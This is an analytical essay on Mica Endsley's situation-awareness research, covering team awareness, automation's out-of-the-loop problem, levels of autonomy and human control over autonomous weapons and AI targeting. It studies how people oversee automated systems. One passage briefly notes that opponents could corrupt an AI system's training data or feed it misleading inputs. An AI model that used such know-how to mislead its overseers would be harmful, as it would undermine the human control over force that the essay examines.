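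Successful teams checked at each step whether everyone had the same picture, questioned their assumptions and planned for things going wrong. In unsuccessful teams, members kept useful information to themselves and went along with the group. Sometimes one person who firmly believed a false picture misled the rest, a problem Endsley and Jones call an "SA Blackhole".

Endsley and Jones do not report the number of teams or their scores, so the size of the video's effect is unclear. The habits they list are observations of teams that had done well or badly, and no one trained teams in these habits to test whether they caused success. The video result is more convincing because the researchers chose which teams saw it, and it suggests that military rehearsals should include departures from the plan.

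### One database with different views

For linked forces, Endsley begins with the task analysis she used for cockpits. The analyst works out each team's SA requirements and finds where they overlap, which determines what the teams need to share at all three levels of SA. A unit needs to know what another unit is doing and how that affects its own mission. A list of positions does not provide this, so Endsley and Jones want units to share their assessments, predictions and the reasons for their decisions. They also recommend joint exercises, so that each team learns enough about the others to interpret what it receives.

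The displays would draw on one database but differ from team to team. Each team could see the battle from its own position, compare it with its own goals, filter out information it did not need and read it in its own terminology. It could also switch to another team's view when the two had to coordinate.

This differs from what many officers meant by shared awareness. Nofi (2000), in *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, quotes two Army generals who told the Senate that situational awareness means knowing where you are, where your friends are and where the enemy is. Nofi objects that commanders also need to know about plans, supplies, command structure and much else. In Endsley's terms, the generals' definition mostly covers level 1. Two units could agree on every position and still expect the enemy to do different things.

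Tailored views may make it harder for two officers to notice that they disagree, because each sees different symbols and details. Errors in a common database also appear in every view. Analysts work out the overlap before the mission, but a surprise can make one unit depend on another that it had no reason to follow. Switching views helps with this only if someone realizes that the other unit now matters.

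Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that by the early 2000s the Pentagon had made shared awareness a central aim of network-centric warfare. Yet Nofi had found no generally accepted objective way to measure situation awareness in individuals or groups, and little evidence on how working at a distance affects shared awareness.

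### The infantry and Army command posts

Meanwhile, the Army was preparing to give its infantry digital systems. In 1998 it held a workshop on SA at Fort Benning, Georgia, and Endsley contributed a paper. Graham and Matthews (1999) report in the proceedings, *Infantry Situation Awareness*, that participants feared leaders would rely too heavily on the new systems, control their subordinates too closely and put off decisions while they waited for "perfect" SA. In one program, users had tended to focus on information from a surveillance aircraft and ignore other sources.

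In *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in the Infantry Operational Environment* (2000), Endsley, Holder and colleagues considered the infantry a harder problem than the cockpit. Soldiers on foot often have no crew station where a designer can put a display, and they depend heavily on each other while noise, smoke and fatigue make it hard to tell what is happening. The report adapts Endsley's individual model and the 1997 team model to these conditions and reviews ways to measure SA.

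The report opens with the North Vietnamese ambush of an American battalion in the Ia Drang Valley in 1965, which caused 276 casualties. The soldiers had been awake for 60 hours and poorly understood their mission, the terrain and the enemy. Endsley and colleagues conclude that poor SA contributed enormously to the defeat. The case illustrates a whole unit lacking SA, but it doesn't isolate the effect of poor SA from the effects of exhaustion, weak training and poor security on the march, which the report also describes.

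The platoon-leader study that followed, *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises* (Strater, Endsley and colleagues, 2001), did measure SA. The researchers first identified what a platoon leader needs to know when fighting in a town. They then tested seven lieutenants who had never led a platoon and seven captains who had, using a simulator in which other people played their commander and squad leaders. Each officer completed four missions. In two, an assault and a defense, the researchers stopped the action three times for SAGAT. The officers first placed friendly forces, enemies and civilians on a map, then answered questions about such things as the greatest threat and the enemy's next move.

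The two groups did not differ in their overall scores, but the captains were better at locating the enemy and their own platoon, and at identifying the strongest enemy position and the greatest threat. The lieutenants were better at identifying the strongest friendly position. Strater and colleagues suggest that officers shift their attention from their own side to the enemy as they gain experience, and that training could speed this up.

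The idea is plausible, and the researchers cite a card-sorting study in which novices likewise asked first for information about friendly forces. But they tested many questions separately on only 14 people, so some of the differences could be chance. The simulator also did not contain the enemy units, only the effects of their actions, so the scorers had to allow some latitude in judging where the officers placed them. An observer rated the captains higher on gathering information and seeing the big picture, but he knew which officers were experienced.

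Later infantry work covered training and less disruptive ways to measure situation awareness. In *Analysis of Infantry Situation Awareness Training Requirements*, Strater, Debra Jones and Endsley asked trainers about the strengths and weaknesses of new platoon leaders, then recommended training programs. In *Use of Immersive Virtual Environments for Measuring and Training Situation Awareness*, Lampton, Riley, Endsley and colleagues tried out questions disguised as ordinary radio calls, so that a squad leader could answer without stopping the exercise.

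The platoon-leader study tested one officer at a time, so it provides little evidence about shared SA. Endsley, of SA Technologies, wrote about higher command in a chapter for Alexander Kott's *The Battle of Cognition* (2008), where she presented SA as a key factor in how well commanders direct a battle. She and her colleagues then compared people's awareness directly in research on command teams.

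*Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, by Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, including Endsley, describes a rescue exercise with 17 participants in separate Army, Navy, Special Forces and joint operations cells. The researchers scored each person with SAGAT, corrected the scores for errors, and measured how similar two people's scores were. Contrary to their expectations, people further from the joint cell, the hub of the organization, had significantly better shared SA. They suggest that the outer teams may have processed more of the information themselves and needed less help from the hub.

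The exercise was small, and that explanation came after the result. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a central headquarters is always the best place from which to share the picture. They also studied 24 people in a battalion command exercise, but had not finished analyzing the results. They describe the effect of shared SA on performance as an open question.

An Army experiment with battle command teams gives another reason not to treat agreement as success. In *Battle Command Teams' Workload* (2005), the command level with the least experience had the most closely matching mental models. The researchers could not tell whether doctrine, training, organization or equipment had prevented the teams from improving their shared models. Without a check against the real situation, close agreement could mean either that a staff was well coordinated or that its members had all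 made the same mistake.

### Whether awareness belongs to people or to the system

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues object to Endsley's starting point, arguing in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006) that awareness in command and control belongs to the whole system of people and tools. In a warship's operations room, one person watches the radar, another identifies contacts and a third controls weapons, while screens and charts hold information that none of them remembers. The ship can respond correctly even though nobody aboard has the full picture. On this view, the right information needs to become active in the right part of the system when a task requires it.

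They also doubt that people in different roles share awareness in the way Endsley describes. A radar operator and a weapons controller may both know where an aircraft is, but one sees a track to maintain and the other a possible target. Their awareness has to be compatible but not identical. This is a fair challenge to the four states of shared SA, which work well for a target's position but less well for what the target means to each person.

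Endsley's reply, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), attributes many criticisms of her model to misreadings. Her definition of team SA already allows people to know different things, and her requirements for shared SA cover only the overlap between their jobs. But she holds that awareness exists only in human minds, so someone still has to notice and understand the information on a chart. This distinction is useful for designers, who could otherwise claim that a system is aware of a threat because it displays a warning, even if nobody is watching the screen.

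Neither side wants to send everything to everyone. They differ most clearly over how to measure awareness. SAGAT blanks the displays and tests each person separately, so it removes the tools that, for Stanton and Salmon, hold part of the awareness. In a laboratory experiment by Gonzalez and Wimisberg, which Gonzalez and colleagues summarize, participants' working memory predicted their SA scores only when the researchers covered the display. An operator who knows where to look can therefore score worse than one with a better memory, even if both would do the job equally well.

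Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and Jennifer Winner proposed a different measure in *Measuring Team Situation Awareness in Decentralized Command and Control Environments* (2006). A team controlling a simulated uncrewed aircraft meets an unexpected obstacle, such as a broken communication link, and the researchers record who notices it, who tells whom and whether the team works around it together. The measure captures coordination that individual questionnaires miss. But it combines awareness with action, which Endsley treats separately, so a team that understands the problem but lacks the means to solve it may look unaware.

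A fair test would use both measures on the same teams and surprise them with an event that forces a change of plan. The displays would stay on, and the researchers could ask their questions through ordinary radio calls, as Lampton and colleagues did. In some trials, the crucial fact would be on a display that the person who needs it has not yet looked at. In others, that person would already know the fact, but the researchers would cut the link to the rest of the team. If teams did well whenever information could reach the right person in time, whatever their members knew beforehand, measures of the whole system would be more useful than individual scores. If what each member already knew predicted success even among teams with equally good communication, Endsley's approach would be more useful. Neither result would settle whether a chart can be "aware", because that depends on how the word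 is defined.

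## Human authority and autonomous defense systems

In their 1997 report, Endsley and Jones listed partly autonomous weapons among the advantages of future forces. They expected some decisions to shift to the weapons themselves. Their example was "Brilliant Pebbles", a concept for missiles or mines with their own sensors and microchips, which could respond to predefined classes of threat. Many such weapons together would give an enemy no single point to attack.

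Endsley and Jones were less enthusiastic in a short passage later in the report. They noted that pilots who worked with automation had become worse at noticing its errors and at taking over by hand, and that loss of SA was a critical part of the problem. They advised examining new battlefield automation carefully for this effect, but did not return to the weapons they had described. The warning became the main theme of Endsley's later work on autonomy.

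### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who oversee automation are often slow to notice a problem, diagnose it, and take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), Endsley gives three causes. Displays often omit information the operator needs or give little feedback on what the system is doing. People are poor at monitoring, and their vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. They also take in information more passively when they watch a machine do a job than when they do it themselves.

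Endsley and Esin Kiris measured the effect in a 1995 experiment. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. The five levels of control ranged from people deciding alone to the system deciding everything. In between, the system gave advice, acted with the person's consent, or acted unless the person vetoed its choice. Then the system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

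Low situation awareness (SA) was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. People kept better SA at intermediate levels of automation than under full automation. Automation mainly reduced their understanding of the situation and left their perception of the basic facts largely intact. This suggests that passivity contributed more to the loss of SA than missing information did. The task was much simpler than combat, and the measured harm was delay, but a delay can be fatal to a pilot.

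Endsley and David Kaber tested 30 people on a simulated control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). While the machine worked normally, performance improved most when it carried out the actions. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Yet situation awareness was higher, and workload lower, when the machine chose between the options. So automation does not always reduce awareness, and its effect depends on which part of the job the machine takes over.

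People can lose much of their situation awareness (SA) when they only monitor automation. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, which Endsley co-wrote, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) used SAGAT to measure people's SA during a set of computer tasks. Participants scored about half as high when they only monitored automation as when they did the tasks themselves.

### Why people should stay in charge

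Congressional testimony from the U.S. Air Force (2015) names Endsley as the author of *Autonomous Horizons*, though the report gives the views of the Chief Scientist's office and not official policy. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Autonomous systems will not handle every situation in the foreseeable future, least of all against an adversary.
2. People must therefore direct these systems and step in when necessary.
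3. Automation lowers the awareness that people need in order to step in.
4. Designers must therefore build systems in which people and machines share SA, and people must decide on the use of force.

Endsley has doubts about autonomous systems because earlier automation worked well in the situations its designers had planned for but needed human help in others. War makes this problem worse because an opponent creates situations that the designers never considered. People process data more slowly and less consistently than machines, but she considers them better at adapting to new situations.

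The experiments give good support to the claim that automation can lower awareness, but much less to the conclusion about force. If people are badly informed when they step in, one could just as well conclude that they should step in less often, or that the military should not use the system at all. Endsley's own conclusion relies on Pentagon policy and the principle that airmen are responsible for their decisions, which is a legal and moral commitment that measurements of situation awareness cannot establish.

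Endsley also argues that even a flawless system needs someone to set its goals, judge whether the mission has succeeded and coordinate it with other forces. This argument justifies human command of a mission, but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

Shortly before the report was published, Endsley told reporters that there were "no plans" to remove people from functions involving weapons release, according to *Autonomous Horizons*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine news item about the coming report. She described uncrewed aircraft that could escort a crewed one and carry extra weapons, with the human flight leader choosing the targets.

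### Passing control back and forth

Endsley's main design proposal is flexible autonomy, an arrangement in which control of a function passes back and forth between a person and an autonomous system as conditions change. The function can be as small as managing a sensor or as large as flying the whole aircraft. She describes six common levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
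|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Nothing | Everything |
| Implementation aiding | Carries out the task, as a guided weapon does | Makes all the decisions |
| SA support | Combines data into information relevant to the person's goals | Decides what to do |
| Decision aiding | Lists and ranks options, such as possible targets | Chooses, although the machine may already have picked the best option |
| Supervisory control | Assesses the situation, decides and acts | Sets goals and intervenes if needed |
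| Full autonomy | Controls the whole function | Neither guides it nor intervenes |

In most cases, the airman would choose the level of autonomy. Endsley expects airmen to allow more when they trust the system with the task, can check its work as it happens, and face less serious consequences if it makes a mistake. For example, an airman might allow less autonomy before a war, when an error could provoke the enemy, than after fighting has begun.

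Endsley advises designers to automate only where necessary and at the lowest level that will do the job. If an operator has too much work, designers should first improve the display, since a better layout may solve the problem without adding a machine the operator also has to understand. She encourages automation that handles routine tasks or integrates information, but is wary of automation that generates options and makes decisions.

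Her experiment with Kaber supports part of this advice. People and the machine performed worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone. But SA was higher when the machine made the choice, which does not fit a general warning against letting machines decide.

Endsley has another reason for caution about machines that recommend decisions. People combine the recommendation with their own view of the situation, so bad advice can lead them into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They may also take longer to decide because they have to consider the advice as well. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns of a similar danger in national security called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine even when the evidence contradicts it.

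Endsley prefers aids that critique a decision the person has already made. A commander would draw up a plan, and the computer would simulate it against many conditions and enemy responses to find its flaws. This way, the person forms an independent judgment first, and the computer does something it is good at. The 2015 report cites a flight-planning experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy in support. But the person has to produce a plan before getting any help, so a critique saves little time when there are many decisions to make.

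Flexible autonomy also conflicts with one of Endsley's guidelines. She tells designers to avoid adding modes, meaning settings in which a system follows different rules, because even highly trained pilots do not fully understand the modes of their flight-control automation. A system that can shift many functions between six levels has a great many states. Endsley wants displays to make the current state obvious, but a pilot who has to track these shifts could still lose much of the awareness that flexible autonomy is meant to protect.

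### When the machine may act alone

Endsley accepts that a machine sometimes has to take control without human approval. The pilot may be unconscious or out of contact, there may be too little time, or a disaster may be seconds away. Her main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. It continuously calculates possible escape paths, takes control at the last possible instant before a crash, levels the wings and returns control to the pilot. She also accepts automatic defense against incoming missiles and against cyberattacks, which may require a response within milliseconds.

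In these cases, she wants the machine to show clearly what it is doing and to allow a manual override. Yet she gives the collision system as an example of full autonomy, which she defines as a person being unable to intervene. An override also does little for an unconscious pilot or someone who has milliseconds to react. These exceptions therefore depend mainly on testing beforehand and keeping the machine's task narrow.

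Automatic protection can itself cause a disaster. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley criticized Boeing for neglecting the human side of its technology. The accompanying account attributes the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, to a system that pushed the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. The system activated in error, and the pilots had not been adequately trained to turn it off.

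For weapons, Endsley relied on the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. If an uncrewed platform loses communications, the policy requires that its semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an authorized person has already chosen. Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off.

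The directive calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is weaker than Endsley's claim that human decision-making is a fundamental requirement for the use of force. A commander could meet it by deciding where and when to activate an autonomous weapon, without seeing each target. The Pentagon kept the standard when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The 2023 version also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions that include supervised defenses against sudden missile attacks.

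### Using the theory of pilots to design machines

Much of the 2015 report applies concepts from Endsley's earlier military work. She repeats her 1988 definition of SA and applies her definition of shared SA, written for human teams, to an airman and a machine. She also repeats the advice that partners should exchange interpretations and predictions as well as data. For instance, a pilot and an autopilot with the same data on the aircraft's position may still work against each other if the pilot decides to abandon a landing while the autopilot is still set to land.

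Endsley also uses her theory of how pilots think as a model for autonomous systems. Such a system would match the current situation to types it had learned, fill gaps in its data with default values, and pursue its goals while watching for events that should change them. This could make the system more adaptable and easier to understand, but it could also give it a pilot's weaknesses. If it relies on expectations to interpret incomplete data, an enemy can deceive it by doing something unusual.

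The idea of a machine sharing SA is also hard to reconcile with Endsley's view that SA exists only in a person's mind. In the U.S. Air Force report, she avoids part of the problem by giving the machine a "situation model", which she calls analogous to human awareness. The machine would display its data, interpretation and predictions so that the airman could notice a disagreement. That works only if the display accurately reflects how the machine reached its decision. Endsley recognized that there might be little explanation of a deep-learning neural network's conclusions.

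These concepts clearly carried over, but her work on information warfare may not have led to her views on autonomy. When she explains the basis for her warnings in 2015, she cites decades of research and experience with automation, much of it in aviation.

### Better machines and rarer failures

Jonathan How, an aerospace engineer at MIT, questioned in 2016 whether greater complexity necessarily makes autonomous systems unreliable. Endsley had argued that more complex hardware has more ways to fail and more complex software has more room for bugs. But engineers often add complexity, such as backup parts or automatic protection, to make a system safer, as they did with the F-16's collision system.

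Endsley's case holds even if complex systems fail only occasionally, provided they fail in ways that a person could correct. An enemy has strong reason to look for such failures. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists several ways an opponent could exploit reliance on autonomy, including corrupting a system's training data and feeding it misleading inputs.

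AI's progress since 2015 is a more serious challenge. Endsley was writing about automation that coped badly with anything its designers had not planned for. In her 2024 interview with the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, she said that AI has "no common sense" and only recognizes statistical patterns. That description no longer fits the best systems, which can work through long, unfamiliar tasks and solve problems that experts could not.

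Her other claims about AI hold up better. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she built on a 1983 paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automation meant to reduce human error can create new problems. Endsley argues that people struggle to understand AI and to compensate for its limits. As a system becomes more capable, its remaining faults and biases become harder to spot, and as it becomes more versatile, people find it harder to judge when to trust it. In 2017 she had described a similar problem, the "automation conundrum," in which operators become less prepared to take over from automation when it fails as it becomes more reliable.

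Better AI weakens Endsley's reason for keeping a person in reserve, but it also makes that person's job harder. Once a machine makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor, the supervisor's interventions could do more harm than good, depending on the task. To find out, testers would have to compare the machine alone with the machine and person together, including against an opponent who tries to fool both. In 2015, Endsley recommended that the military test decision aids by measuring the combined performance of the person and the machine.

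*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a National Academies committee that Endsley chaired, extended her approach to AI. The committee worked for a unit of the Air Force Research Laboratory. The report treats people's awareness of an AI system's status, the information it has and its likely performance as critical to overseeing it. It cites the Air Force's 2015 report for this point, so it partly continues Endsley's work and is not independent confirmation. But the committee also included Nancy Cooke, who had co-developed a different way of measuring team awareness.

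Endsley has continued to work on these questions. In September 2025, she was a co-author of a panel paper by Tossell, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Charting New Frontiers in Cognitive Security*, on what makes people and systems susceptible to manipulation through information. A year later, she was a listed speaker at the National Academies' *Trust and Transparency in Human-AI Teams Webinar* (2026), whose topics included when AI should defer to human judgment. The 2024 interview appears to be the latest detailed account of her views on AI in her own words.

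### Decisions too fast for people

Another objection is that a force that waits for people to decide will lose to one that does not. Endsley's earlier work gives this some support, since she and William Jones argued in 1997 that the side with the faster OODA loop gains control of the battle. The Air Force's follow-up report, *Autonomous Horizons: The Way Forward*, adds that potential adversaries are investing in the same technology.

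Endsley's exceptions answer the objection in cases where time is actually short. A ship's crew has no time to discuss an incoming missile, but planners may have hours or days to choose a building to bomb, so the need for speed in missile defense does not justify rushing their decision.

Lost communications are a harder problem. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. A person may then have plenty of time to decide but no way to reach the weapon. The 2012 directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to continue against targets that a person has already selected. A person still chooses the target, but has to predict what will be there when the weapon arrives. The decision therefore depends on what Endsley calls level 3 SA, and civilians may move into the area after the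 last human check.

### Approving AI's targets in 2026

In March 2026, the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was using AI in its strikes on Iran during a feud with Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Later reports differ on what such systems do for their users. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the department's program as a way to streamline routine tasks so that operators can focus on what matters most. ARI argues that under realistic conditions, supervision by a person "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene, turns into rubber-stamping because of automation bias, short decision times and the difference in speed between people and machines.

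Endsley's research gives reasons to take ARI's warning seriously. One of her examples of decision aiding is a recommended target list, and this is the level at which bad advice can mislead the person who makes the final choice. An officer who approves every target on such a list has formal authority over each strike but may have little independent understanding of any of them. The Pentagon also cannot assume that AI will give officers more time to think, because automation has often added to people's workload when they were already busiest.

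In her experiments, people using automation reacted more slowly and were less aware of the situation, but the size of the loss depended on what the machine did and how much control people kept. The results therefore do not show that oversight always fails. Under her approach, an officer would assess a proposed target before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the AI would then look for problems such as old intelligence or civilians nearby. This would preserve the officer's judgment but give up some of the speed that makes AI attractive for targeting.

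The Pentagon could measure this trade-off in exercises by planting targets that officers ought to reject. Working at the pace of a real campaign, some officers would receive the AI's recommendation first, while others would make their own assessment and then receive a critique. If neither group rejected many of the planted targets, requiring human approval would make someone responsible for each strike but do little to prevent mistakes.
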